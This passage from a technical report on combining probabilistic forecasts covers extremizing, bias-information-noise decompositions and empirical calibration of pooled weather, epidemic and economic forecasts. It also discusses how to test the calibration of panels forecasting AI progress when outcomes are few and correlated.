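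Anti-extremizing can be right even when forecasters share no evidence, if their forecasts fall on both sides of the base rate. For example, the base rate might be 10% and two forecasters might say 5% and 30%. In a normal version of the model, where each forecaster has two private observations as informative as the prior, the best forecast is about 15%. This is closer to the base rate than the average probability, 17.5%, but further from it than the average probit, which corresponds to 14%. Whether a pool "extremizes" therefore depends on which average it is compared with.

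Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted such a pool to three machine-learning models' forecasts on two datasets. One covered about 1.06 million American mortgages, 8.5% of which defaulted, and the other about 73,000 used cars, 12.3% of which were defective. The fitted pool was less extreme than the average in about a fifth of cases in each dataset. It scored best in the comparison, but narrowly. Its logarithmic loss for the mortgages was 0.2327, compared with 0.2329 for an extremized average of log odds and 0.2347 for the plain average. The published version of the paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, covers more datasets and reports anti-extremizing in 18% to 73% of cases. Anti-extremizing was much more common when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

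These pools estimate the overlap from thousands of past cases. For a one-off question, one can instead ask forecasters to predict each other's answers, as in the previous section. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes the estimate 3f − 2g, where f is the average forecast and g is the average prediction of what others will say. In that section's model with three forecasters, this estimate is the best forecast because g equals the shared evidence C.

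It also distinguishes the two coin cases. Forecasters who know they saw the same flip each predict that the other will say 2/3, so the estimate stays at 2/3. Forecasters who know they saw different flips each allow for the chance that the other saw tails and ruled out the two-headed coin. Their average prediction is 5/9, which gives an estimate of 8/9. This is higher than the correct 4/5 but closer to it than 2/3 is.

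### Bias, information and noise

Real forecasters presumably differ in both their information and their errors. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model that includes both. In its first example, forecasters estimate the probability that a fair coin tossed twice will land heads both times. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should always say 25%. One who has seen the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. All the variation in this second forecaster's estimates comes from information, and their covariance with the outcome equals their variance.

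A forecaster might instead hear two results and take them for the two tosses, when one belongs to an unrelated coin. This forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The average forecast is still 25%, so there is no bias. The variance is 0.1875 and the covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, so the remaining 0.125 is noise. The expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.125 for the forecaster who saw only the first toss and about 0.19 for the one who knew nothing, so the noise worsens the score by more than the information improves it.

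The full model resembles the Gaussian one above, with a normal variable that determines the event and another that represents each forecaster's reading of the evidence. Bias is the difference between the two variables' means, information is their covariance, and noise is the rest of the reading's variance. Separating the three requires assuming that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they were aware, they would correct for both, and their forecasts would look like those of unbiased people with less information.

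Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before resolution on Good Judgment questions that were open for at most 180 days. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. The project had tried to improve forecasts by training people in probabilistic reasoning, having them work in teams, and grouping the best forecasters together. Each method helped mostly by reducing noise. This is surprising for the training, which warned people against biases such as overconfidence. Untrained individuals had an estimated bias of 0.46 on the probit scale, and trained ones 0.45. With the estimated base rate of 19%, a bias of 0.46 would lead someone with no other information to say 33%, so both groups considerably overestimated the chance of change.

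The same four researchers then used the model to study pooling methods in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022). They found that averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 through lower noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 through higher bias and lost information. Averaging probits avoided most of this loss. A more complex method, which extremizes the average probit by an amount that depends on how much the forecasters disagree, improved noise, bias and information, and about half of its gain came from lower noise.

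These results give errors a much larger role than the earlier work did. *Partial Information Framework* had concluded from tournament data that differences in information matter more than measurement error, because pools based on information differences outperformed pools based on measurement error. In the 2021 paper, adding bias and noise to the model improved its predictions, while allowing for differences in information had little effect. Both findings can be right, since extremizing may help for reasons that have little to do with private information. For example, in the 2022 paper, extremizing forecasts made long before the resolution helped more by reducing bias than by merging information. Merging information became the larger benefit only closer to the resolution.

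The model suggests another reason why superforecaster teams need little extremizing. People who have debated a question at length have few private facts left, so their remaining disagreement is probably almost all noise. When nearly everyone in a crowd came from the same team, the elaborate method did worse than the plain average of probits because it still treated part of the disagreement as private information.

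### What a fitted exponent measures

An exponent of 2 reflects the confidence of a panel's members as much as the amount of private information they have, and the coin example shows that the pooled forecasts alone can't separate the two. Suppose some forecasters overreact to a head by squaring the odds of 2 to 1, so they say 4/5 when they should say 2/3. The table shows the exponent that turns the answer both forecasters give into the right one.

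| Each forecaster's answer after one head | Same flip | Different flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (calibrated) | 1 | 2 |
| 4/5 (overconfident) | ½ | 1 |

An exponent of 1 could therefore come from calibrated people with identical information or from overconfident people with separate information. In general, if differences in information require an exponent of m, and every forecaster raises the correct odds to a power k, the best exponent for the average log odds is m/k. Baron and colleagues' estimate of 1.78 could come from calibrated forecasters with m = 1.78, from overconfident forecasters with m = 2.67 and k = 1.5, or from overly cautious forecasters who all had the same information. Their estimate of how far forecasters shrink their log odds depends on the first explanation. They acknowledge that overconfidence could reduce or reverse the effect, and in later data they found best exponents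 below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

Noise and bias also make the exponent harder to interpret. Noise raises the exponent for the mean probability, as the simulation showed. If forecasters overestimate the chance of change and most questions resolve as "no", an exponent above 1 will help by pushing low probabilities lower, even if no forecaster has private information. A recalibration with two parameters, such as the beta transformation, can separate this bias from the other effects.

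Individual forecasters' records help narrow down the causes. In the coin example, events that the overconfident forecasters give an 80% chance happen only two thirds of the time. But noise makes individual records harder to interpret too. In simulations by Satopää and colleagues, noise made forecasters overconfident or underconfident depending on how the irrelevant evidence was correlated with the relevant evidence. An individual's overconfidence may also disappear in the average if it comes from independent noise, or survive if everyone overreacts to the same news.

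An exponent may therefore not transfer from one panel to another. The Good Judgment forecasters had all received some instruction in calibration and knew their forecasts would be graded by Brier score. Applying their exponent of 2.43 to an untrained and more confident panel would turn a pooled 70% into 89%, when the right correction might be toward 50%. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, also objects that extremizing adds a parameter the analyst is free to choose.

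### Pools of language-model forecasts

AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. It is easy to run a system several times and average the answers, but the runs share their training data and every parameter of the model. If they also read the same documents, they all have the same information, and the partial information framework gives no reason to extremize their average. An exponent above 1 might still help if the model's probabilities are too close to 50%, but it would be correcting the model's calibration, and a single run would need the same correction.

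*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the bias, information and noise model to such pools. The study compared versions of a language model trained with different rewards for accurate forecasts, pooled five runs of each, and divided each version's improvement over the untrained model into the three components. The version trained on the Brier score gained most from information and little from lower noise. A version trained on the logarithmic score gained comparatively more from lower noise. With two other rewards, noise increased and offset part of the gains from bias and information. The components are estimates from the fitted model, and their sum differs from the observed improvement by one or two percent of the untrained model's Brier score.

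The comparison is between training methods, so it does not measure how much pooling contributed, but it shows that noise still mattered after averaging five runs. Some of this noise may be random variation that more runs would remove. The rest would be errors that vary from question to question but are the same in every run, as when a model consistently misreads a certain kind of evidence. The bias, information and noise model counts these errors as noise too, although averaging more runs would not remove them. Models from different companies may also share such errors, to the extent that they learned from the same text.

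## Evidence from weather, epidemics and economic surveys

Meteorologists, epidemiologists and economists have checked thousands of pooled forecasts against outcomes. As the theory predicts, linear pools were too wide when they combined statistical models whose forecasts had realistic widths. They were sometimes still too narrow when the individual forecasts were overconfident.

### Temperatures and stock returns

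Gneiting and Ranjan tested their corrections on two-day forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. The eight ensemble members came from one regional weather model, which the University of Washington ran with eight sets of starting and boundary data. Each run gives one temperature, so they turned it into a normal distribution by correcting the member's average bias and setting the standard deviation from the member's errors over 500 training days. They fitted the pools to the same days, then tested the individual forecasts and the pools on the next 559.

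| | PIT variance | Typical standard deviation (°C) | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight members | 0.067 to 0.074 | 1.96 to 2.21 | −2.17 to −2.04 |
| Linear pool | 0.057 | 2.15 | −2.01 |
| Spread-adjusted pool, c = 0.77 | 0.070 | 1.79 | −1.96 |
| Beta-transformed pool, α = β = 1.47 | 0.072 | 1.77 | −1.96 |

The linear pool beat the best member by 0.03, and correcting its width added another 0.05. The figures can also be used to check the rule that disagreement counts twice. The members' weighted average variance was about 3.9 and the pool's variance was 4.6, so disagreement accounted for the other 0.7. If the members' own widths were right, the pool's variance should have been 3.9 minus 0.7, for a standard deviation of about 1.8. Both corrections gave nearly that value without using the rule.

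Even the corrected pools were somewhat too wide on the test days, since a PIT variance of 0.07 is still below 0.083. The individual members were also too wide on those days, so the weather may have been easier to predict than during training. Bias could also explain part of the low variance, because the histograms were skewed.

Sharing a data source can affect the weights members receive. Two of the eight runs used data from the same American centre. The more accurate run received the largest weight in the linear pool, 0.39, and the other received zero.

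The second case study was the earlier example of two models of daily stock returns, applied to the S&P 500 index with 4,133 days for fitting and 4,298 for testing. The linear pool was slightly too wide, with a PIT variance of 0.079, and the corrections raised the variance to 0.083 and 0.084. The fitted c was 0.94.

Pooling did little harm because the two models gave nearly the same expected return, which is close to zero on any given day. Based on the fitted parameters, disagreement between the models made up roughly 1% of the pool's variance, compared with about 15% in Seattle.

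### Influenza: a corrected width and a new bias

*Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza* (Wattanachit, Ray and colleagues, 2022) pooled 27 models from FluSight, the influenza forecasting exercise that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run since 2013. The models forecast the percentage of doctor's visits that were for influenza-like illness, one to four weeks ahead, nationally and in ten regions. The test covered three seasons, from 2016–17 to 2018–19, or about 4,000 forecasts if a season has 30 weeks. For each test season, the researchers fitted the pools to all earlier seasons back to 2010–11.

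The linear pool was too wide at every horizon. The beta transformation removed the excess width, but the corrected forecasts were then consistently too low, especially at longer horizons and in the last two seasons, one of which (2017–18) was among the most severe in years. This bias is harder to see in a wide distribution, because an outcome that would land in the upper tail of a narrower one still falls well inside it.

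The corrected forecasts still scored better. The average logarithmic score was −3.06 for the linear pool, −3.03 for the beta-transformed pool and −3.02 for a more flexible version that mixes two beta transformations. A gain of 0.03 means the pool gave about 3% more probability to the range that contained the outcome. But the corrected pools' scores varied more from one forecast to the next, and their calibration was better in the training seasons than in the test seasons. Wattanachit and colleagues suspect overfitting. They add that the linear pool may suit users who most want to avoid missing a severe season.

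The corrected pools also needed unequal weights to do well. With equal weights, the beta-transformed pool was about as well calibrated as the weighted version in training but clearly worse in the test seasons.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2021) separates the two steps that the beta-transformed pool combines, and recalibrates a forecaster directly from the distribution of past probability integral transform (PIT) values. Wattanachit and colleagues note that both studies found that influenza pools scored better when they took calibration into account.

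### COVID-19: outliers and unstable records

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began pooling weekly forecasts in April 2020, and the CDC based its official forecasts on the results. Teams submitted percentiles of reported deaths, and later of cases, for each state one to four weeks ahead. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Hub chose its pooling rule. The Hub started with the mean of the teams' percentiles and switched to the median in July 2020.

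The reason was outliers, more than calibration. In most weeks the mean and the median scored about the same, but the mean occasionally failed badly. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a backlog of old deaths as if they were new, and the teams' forecasts came to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single absurd forecast can move the mean of the percentiles without limit, while the median barely changes. (A linear pool would also limit the damage to most percentiles, since one team in 30 controls only about 3% of the probability, but its extreme percentiles could still be absurd.)

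Pooled forecasts of deaths were roughly centred but too narrow under both pooling rules, and neither rule was consistently better calibrated. Pooled forecasts of cases were too low, especially under the median. The median's 95% intervals were usually about as wide as a typical team's, so they did not offset the overconfidence that most teams shared.

Ray and colleagues also tested pools that used the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave more weight to those that scored better. During development, weighting improved forecasts of both cases and deaths. The researchers then held the method fixed and evaluated it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Weighting still improved forecasts of deaths but made forecasts of cases worse.

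Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so a good model can use cases to predict a turn in deaths, and a few teams forecast deaths well throughout. Cases have no comparable early signal. In July 2021 only one model predicted the rapid rise of the Delta variant, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave subsided, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The weighted pool had started to give it more weight just as its forecasts began to fail. Much the same happened with another model during the Omicron wave in January 2022.

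Recalibrating individual teams' forecasts looks more promising in this setting. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) applied a method called MultiQT to the Hub's forecasts of deaths. The range between a forecaster's 1st and 99th percentiles should contain 98% of outcomes, but many teams' ranges contained well under that share. MultiQT brought coverage closer to the stated levels at all four horizons, although this alone does not show how a pool of the recalibrated forecasts would perform.

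### Percentile forecasts of influenza

The studies used one pooling rule for seasonal influenza and another for COVID-19, so they cannot show how much the rule mattered. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* describes software that can apply either rule to the same forecasts.

To compute the linear pool when teams submit percentiles, the software must first draw a smooth curve through each team's percentiles and assume a shape for the tails, normal by default. It then takes an equal number of values from each team's curve and calculates the percentiles of the combined set. The assumed tails affect the outermost percentiles most.

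The CDC combines influenza forecasts from about 30 academic and industry teams (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*). In 2024–25, 38 models submitted enough forecasts for the CDC to evaluate, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. The models forecast hospital admissions in 53 regions at three horizons, with 23 percentiles for each forecast. The official pool takes the median of the teams' values at each percentile.

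*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* gives that pool's recent coverage. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| Season | Inside the 50% interval | Inside the 90% interval | Inside the 90% but outside the 50% interval | Outside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 50% | 86% | 36% | 14% |
| 2024–25 | 50% | 76% | 26% | 24% |
| If calibrated | 50% | 90% | 40% | 10% |

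The middle of the distribution was right in both seasons, but the tails were too thin, particularly in 2024–25. A correction would have to treat the tails separately, because multiplying every width by a factor large enough to fix the 90% interval would make the 50% interval too wide. A beta transformation with equal parameters has the same limitation. A PIT histogram would show a flat centre with spikes at both ends, or at one end if the misses were all in the same direction.

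### COVID-19 scenarios: months ahead

A sister project, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, made projections 12 to 52 weeks ahead instead of one to four. Four to nine teams took part in each round, all using the same assumptions about matters such as vaccination and new variants. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers 14 rounds. From the fourth round on, the hub used a trimmed linear pool, which drops the highest and lowest of the teams' values and averages the rest.

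| Weekly outcome | Median coverage of a single model's 95% intervals | Coverage of the pool's 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40% | 79% |
| Hospital admissions | 42% | 80% |
| Deaths | 42% | 78% |

The individual models were severely overconfident. If errors were normal and unbiased, 40% coverage would mean that a model's standard deviations were about a quarter of the right size. The pool's 79% coverage corresponds to about two thirds. Pooling helped a great deal, because it widened the forecasts to reflect disagreement between models and reduced the error, but the pooled forecasts were still too narrow. The pool scored better overall than the untrimmed linear pool and the median of the quantiles, and it ranked first on 19 of 42 targets, more often than any single model.

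These projections depended on assumptions that could fail, so the researchers tried to separate modelling errors from failed assumptions by concentrating on weeks in which the scenarios still resembled reality. In half of the rounds, variants that no scenario had anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection, which ruled out 79 of the 400 projection weeks. An ordinary forecast should be judged on such weeks too, because it should be wide enough to allow for surprises of this kind.

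The hub chose the linear pool because it thought the teams' differences represented real alternatives. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend choosing a pooling method on this basis when nobody can check the results against outcomes. They simulated an epidemic with four models that differed in how fast the disease spread. In two of them immunity fades, which leads to far more infections over a year, and in the other two it lasts.

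For the total number of cases, the linear pool of the four models scored better than the quantile average on 84% of simulated outcomes. The quantile average put much of its probability between the two possibilities, where few outcomes fell. But for the size of the peak, which comes before fading immunity matters, the quantile average scored better 71% of the time when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates.

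### Inflation: does disagreement predict error?

Knüppel and Krüger tested whether disagreement in a linear pool helps forecast the size of errors. They pooled two forecasts of US inflation with equal weights, for 170 quarters from 1976 to 2018, at horizons of one to five quarters. One forecast took its central value from a survey of professionals and its width from the survey's past errors. The other came from a purely statistical model of inflation. They compared the ordinary linear pool with their centered version, which removes disagreement and needs no fitting. The table shows logarithmic scores with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

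| Quarters ahead | Linear pool | Centered pool | Centered pool with fitted spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.391 | 1.396 | 1.406 |
| 2 | 1.502 | 1.498 | 1.498 |
| 3 | 1.534 | 1.521 | 1.495 |
| 4 | 1.589 | 1.576 | 1.560 |
| 5 | 1.669 | 1.656 | 1.641 |

Removing disagreement improved the score for forecasts two or more quarters ahead, and the improvement was statistically significant at three, four and five quarters. Both members' stated variances were already larger than their squared errors, so adding disagreement widened the gap.

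For forecasts one quarter ahead, disagreement between the two members helped somewhat to predict the size of the error. The survey-based member was far more accurate at that horizon and its best weight was about 0.95, so the equally weighted pool matched the earlier case of one accurate and one poor forecaster. At five quarters, the members were closer in accuracy, with a best weight of about 0.6 on the survey-based member, and disagreement helped very little.

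Knüppel and Krüger re-estimated the fitted corrections each quarter from all the data then available, starting with ten observations. On the logarithmic score, neither the spread-adjusted nor the beta-transformed linear pool was significantly better than the centered pool at any horizon. Fitting the spread after removing disagreement gave the best scores at most horizons beyond the first. Knüppel and Krüger suggest that the data may have been too limited for the fitted corrections to do better.

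### Professional forecasters and the same data releases

These pools consisted mostly of models. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, is more like a panel of people answering questions about AI. Respondents assign probabilities to ranges of growth and inflation, and the bank publishes the average, which is a linear pool. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs a similar survey. According to *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024), the probabilities in the ECB survey come mostly from judgement, not from formal models.

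*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), by Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed, examined individual American forecasts from 1982 to 2022. The study divided each squared error by the variance the forecaster had stated, so an average ratio of 1 means the stated uncertainty was right. For horizons of one to two years, the ratio was between 2 and 4 for both growth and inflation, so typical errors were 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters expected. For horizons under a year, the ratio was below 1, so the same people were underconfident.

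These ratios are weaker evidence at long horizons than they appear, because 40 years contain few independent two-year periods. For growth, the ratio was significantly above 1 only beyond six quarters. For inflation, the 90% intervals included 1 at every horizon. The ratios also depend on how one converts probabilities for ranges into a variance. Del Negro and his co-authors used a flexible method and found that the common alternative, fitting a beta distribution, made a big difference at long horizons.

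By the earlier variance calculation, a linear pool has the right width when its members' average squared error exceeds their average stated variance by twice their disagreement. If the squared error is twice the stated variance, disagreement must therefore be half the stated variance, and if it is four times, disagreement must be one and a half times the stated variance. With less disagreement than that, the pool is too narrow. If the squared error is smaller than the stated variance, the pool is too wide however closely the forecasters agree. Pooling the same survey by the same rule can therefore produce a forecast that is too narrow for next year and too wide for the current year.

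*Professional forecasters can't forecast* (Irish Times, 2024) describes another study of the same survey, covering 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but correct only 23% of the time, and when they were 100% confident they were right about two thirds of the time. These results do not contradict the finding of underconfidence at short horizons, because they do not separate short horizons from long ones, and because a forecaster can miss the chosen range when the forecast is off-centre, even if the range's width was reasonable.

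Professional forecasters all see the same official statistics on the same day. Sharing these data harms calibration only if forecasters misinterpret them. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, find that forecasters revise their expectations too much, and that they overreact to some public signals and underreact to others. They attribute this partly to forecasters' overconfidence in their own information. When most of a panel overreacts to the same release, its members share the error, and a linear pool does not widen to allow for it.

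Stated uncertainty is also a poor guide to future changes in volatility. Del Negro (2024), in *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?*, concludes that forecasters cannot predict which uncertainty regime is coming, but have a good grasp of the one they are in. A pooled forecast that widens from one year to the next may therefore be a reliable sign of larger errors over the next few months, but not over the next two years.

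### How the fields compare

| Forecasts | What the members shared | Pooling rule | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle temperatures | One weather model | Linear | Too wide |
| S&P 500 returns | Price history | Linear | Slightly too wide |
| Influenza-like illness, 2016–19 | Surveillance data | Linear | Too wide |
| Influenza admissions, 2023–25 | Surveillance data | Quantile median | Right in the middle, tails too thin |
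| COVID-19 deaths, up to 4 weeks | Reported cases and deaths | Quantile mean or median | Too narrow |
| COVID-19 scenarios, up to a year | Data and stated assumptions | Trimmed linear | Too narrow |
| US inflation, up to 5 quarters | Past inflation data | Linear | Too wide |
| US growth, over 6 quarters | Official statistics | None (individuals) | Too narrow |

The members' own calibration helps explain why some pools were too wide and others too narrow. The amount of shared evidence can't explain it, because members shared most of their evidence in all these fields. The Seattle forecasts had standard deviations that matched past errors, and the inflation models' variances were somewhat too large, so their linear pools were too wide. The COVID-19 scenario models were so overconfident that linear pooling only partly corrected the problem, and the pool was still too narrow.

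How much information the members shared affected how much the pool differed from them. The Seattle and S&P 500 forecasts give the clearest comparison, because their members were close to calibrated and both pools were linear. Disagreement among members made up about 15% of the pool's variance for Seattle and 1% for the S&P 500, and the fitted spread adjustments were 0.77 and 0.94, respectively. But low disagreement is only a rough measure of shared information, since forecasters may also agree because they make the same mistake. None of these studies measured the overlap in members' information directly.

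The forecast horizon also seems to matter. The short-range forecasts that were too narrow were those of influenza and COVID-19. They used quantile averages, and a linear pool would probably have been wider. At longer range, the COVID-19 scenarios were too narrow even with a linear pool, and professional forecasters of growth were overconfident. Forecasts of inflation up to five quarters ahead are an exception, but the two forecasts in that pool took their widths from statistical models of past volatility rather than from judgement.

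### What carries over to panels on AI

The methods apply to AI without modification. A PIT is interpreted the same way for a benchmark score as for a temperature, and the variance identities hold for any quantity. The pooling rule should also have the same effect: if forecasters of AI progress disagree, a linear pool of their distributions will be wider than a quantile average. Anyone who publishes a quantile median for an AI question could easily publish the linear pool too, provided the individual forecasts still exist.

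Questions about AI often have horizons of a year or more, and most answers rely on judgement, so the COVID-19 scenarios and long-range growth forecasts are better guides than daily temperature forecasts. They suggest that individual forecasters of AI will tend to be overconfident, which favours the linear pool until there are enough outcomes to check their calibration. This is only a starting assumption, because each case comes from an unusual period or contains few independent outcomes.

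Fitted parameters do not carry over from one field to another. Applying the beta transformation from Seattle, with α = β = 1.47, to the COVID-19 scenario pool would have narrowed a pool that was already too narrow. If errors were normal, the coverage of its 95% intervals would have dropped from 79% to about 68%. Even within one field, a correction fitted to earlier influenza seasons left the forecasts too low in later ones, and weights based on 12 weeks of COVID-19 forecasts failed when a new variant arrived. Corrections based on past AI forecasts could also fail after a new training method or a sudden increase in computing power.

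Outcomes are also far less frequent in AI forecasting. The Seattle weather forecasts yield one every day and FluSight yields dozens every week, although those from neighbouring regions are related. Inflation forecasts yield four a year, and even with 170 quarters of data, the fitted corrections of the linear pool did not significantly improve the logarithmic score compared with removing disagreement. A panel that resolved 20 numerical questions about AI each year would need more than eight years to collect 170 outcomes, and by then the systems in the first questions would be long obsolete.

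## Testing with few and correlated outcomes

A panel on AI might resolve 20 numerical questions in a year. The histogram of their probability integral transform (PIT) values will be uneven even if every forecast was calibrated, so one must test whether it is more uneven than chance would make it. The standard test has little power with so few outcomes. It also assumes that the outcomes are independent, which outcomes about AI often are not.

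### Testing for slope and curvature

Pearson's chi-square test adds up (count − expected count)²/(expected count) over the histogram's K bins. If there are many independent outcomes, a calibrated forecaster's total follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which has mean K − 1.

The chi-square statistic does not depend on the order of the bins. The software documentation *flatness package, illustrated with weather ensemble forecasts* shows this with 420 random whole numbers from 1 to 21. Their histogram looks fairly flat and has a chi-square statistic of 26.7. Sorting the 21 counts from lowest to highest produces an obvious slope, but the statistic is still 26.7, which is not significant at the 5% level.

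Ian Jolliffe and Cristina Primo proposed splitting the statistic into parts, each of which measures one kind of departure from a flat histogram. RDocumentation's *SpecsVerification* defines the two most useful parts by projecting the deviations from the expected count onto a straight line and a parabola. The linear part measures slope, which indicates bias, and the quadratic part measures curvature, which indicates dispersion. For a flat histogram, the two parts are independent and each has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

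Suppose 40 PITs fall into five equal bins with counts of 13, 7, 5, 6 and 9. The expected count is 8 per bin, so the deviations are 5, −1, −3, −2 and 1. The weights are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for slope, and 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2 for curvature. Each part is the square of the weighted sum of the deviations, divided by 8 times the sum of the squared weights.

| Part | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
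|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.01 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Curvature | 3.94 | 1 | 0.047 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Whole chi-square statistic | 5.00 | 4 | 0.29 |

Nearly all the unevenness is a U-shape. The ordinary test misses this pattern because it compares the total unevenness with what four different kinds would produce together by chance. However, an analyst who tests both slope and curvature has two chances of a false alarm. The usual remedy is to require a p-value below 2.5% for each, which the curvature here would not meet.

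Elmore's *Alternatives to the Chi-Square Test for Evaluating Rank Histograms from Ensemble Forecasts* (2005) recommends the Cramér–von Mises family of tests, which take account of order and suit small samples. These compare the sorted PITs, z₁ to zₙ, with the values that n evenly spread PITs would have:

W² = 1/(12n) + Σ(zᵢ − (2i − 1)/(2n))².

Two variants of this statistic are particularly useful. Watson's version subtracts n(z̄ − ½)², which measures how far the average PIT z̄ is from ½, so it responds mainly to dispersion. The Anderson–Darling version gives more weight to the tails, where overly narrow forecasts do worst.

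*On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (Heinrich, 2020) reports that Daniel Wilks compared three tests and recommended the chi-square test. This does not contradict Elmore, because none of the three tests takes the order of the bins into account.

### Choosing the number of bins

Meteorologists usually draw a histogram with one bin for each possible rank. Heinrich argues that this is often too many bins for judging the histogram by eye. More than 15 statisticians labelled 432 histograms as uniform or not. Four out of five of their answers matched a simple rule that classifies a histogram as non-uniform if the chi-square statistic, divided by the number of outcomes, exceeds 0.1.

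Heinrich then calculated how often this rule would reject a calibrated forecaster. With 100 outcomes, it would do so about 5% of the time with five bins and about a third of the time with nine. With 50 outcomes, the rate is about a third even with five bins. The same rule applied to 20 outcomes would reject a calibrated forecaster about a third of the time with three bins and more than 98% of the time with ten.

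Heinrich recommends at most five bins for fewer than 100 outcomes, and three for very few outcomes. Two bins are never enough, because they can show a slope but not a U or a hump. These recommendations apply only to charts. A formal test should use the original ranks or PITs, because merging them into wider bins discards information.

### How little ten questions can show

The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fall outside the forecasts' central 50% intervals. If the intervals are correct and the questions independent, the number of misses in ten has the same distribution as the number of heads in ten fair coin tosses. The probability of eight or more misses is then (45 + 10 + 1)/1024 = 56/1024, or about 5.5%, so significance at the 5% level requires at least nine misses.

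Overconfident forecasters often pass such a test. If the distributions are normal, a forecaster whose standard deviations are three quarters of the correct size misses 61% of the time, but has only a 19% chance of eight or more misses in ten. Even with standard deviations half the correct size, that chance is only 48%.

The PIT variance uses more of the information in each outcome, but it is also imprecise. With 20 independent outcomes, a calibrated forecaster's PIT variance, measured around one half, has a standard error of 0.017, so values from 0.05 to 0.117 are consistent with calibration. That range includes 0.111, the PIT variance of the forecaster whose standard deviations are three quarters of the correct size. Detecting this fault with 80% probability would take more than 60 independent outcomes.

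### One surge lifts many outcomes

Questions about AI tend to resolve together. A better training method or a jump in computing power can raise scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge in the same year, so that outcomes on all of them exceed the forecasts. A simple model for this writes the PIT of question i as

Zᵢ = Φ(√ρ G + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The common factor G is the year's general surprise, and εᵢ is the part of the surprise that belongs to question i alone. All of these are independent standard normal variables. The expression in brackets is also standard normal, so each PIT is uniform and the forecasts are calibrated for any ρ between 0 and 1.

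Suppose seven questions all resolve above the forecast median. If the questions were independent, this would have a probability of 1/128, or 0.8%, and would look like strong evidence that the panel underestimates progress. With ρ = 0.5, the probability is 1/8, because Zᵢ is then above one half exactly when εᵢ is larger than −G. All seven outcomes are therefore above their medians when −G is the smallest of eight independent draws from the same distribution, and each of the eight is equally likely to be the smallest. By the same argument, every possible number of outcomes above the median, from none to seven, has a probability of 1/8.

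The table shows how the common factor affects three results for calibrated forecasts.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven outcomes above the median | 0.8% | 5.2% | 12.5% |
| Eight or more misses of the central 50% interval in ten | 5.5% | 7.9% | 15% |
| Standard deviation of the mean PIT of 20 questions | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Nobody can estimate ρ from a single year, because G takes only one value that year. It therefore makes sense to report a p-value for each of several values of ρ, not only for independent questions.

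### Effective sample size

If n PITs have an average correlation of r, their mean is as precise as the mean of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Twenty questions with r = 0.5 are thus worth about 1.9 independent questions. A hundred are worth 2.0, and no number of questions from the same year would be worth more than two.

More years help much more. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, derived the corresponding formula for elections. With N results in each of T elections, a correlation of r within each election and none between elections, the variance of an average is

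σ²(1 − r)/(NT) + σ²r/T,

where σ² is the variance of a single result. More results per election reduce the first term but not the second. Applied to AI, 20 questions in each of five years are worth 9.5 independent ones, if the years themselves are independent. A surge that lasts several years would make them worth less.

Grimmer and colleagues simulated American presidential elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model and compared the model's own forecast with four rivals. The model's forecast was perfect because the simulated results were drawn from it. Even with about 50 state results per election, it took 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, for Brier scores on those results to reliably distinguish this forecast from each rival. The simulation assumed that the underlying conditions never changed, which is even less realistic for AI than for elections.

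Correlation weakens tests of dispersion less than tests of the mean PIT. With ρ = 0.5, the squared distances of the PITs from one half have a correlation of only about 0.2, so 20 questions give about as much information about dispersion as four independent ones. Years of fast and slow progress move the mean PIT in opposite directions, but both push outcomes into the tails.

### Why a calibrated panel can look biased

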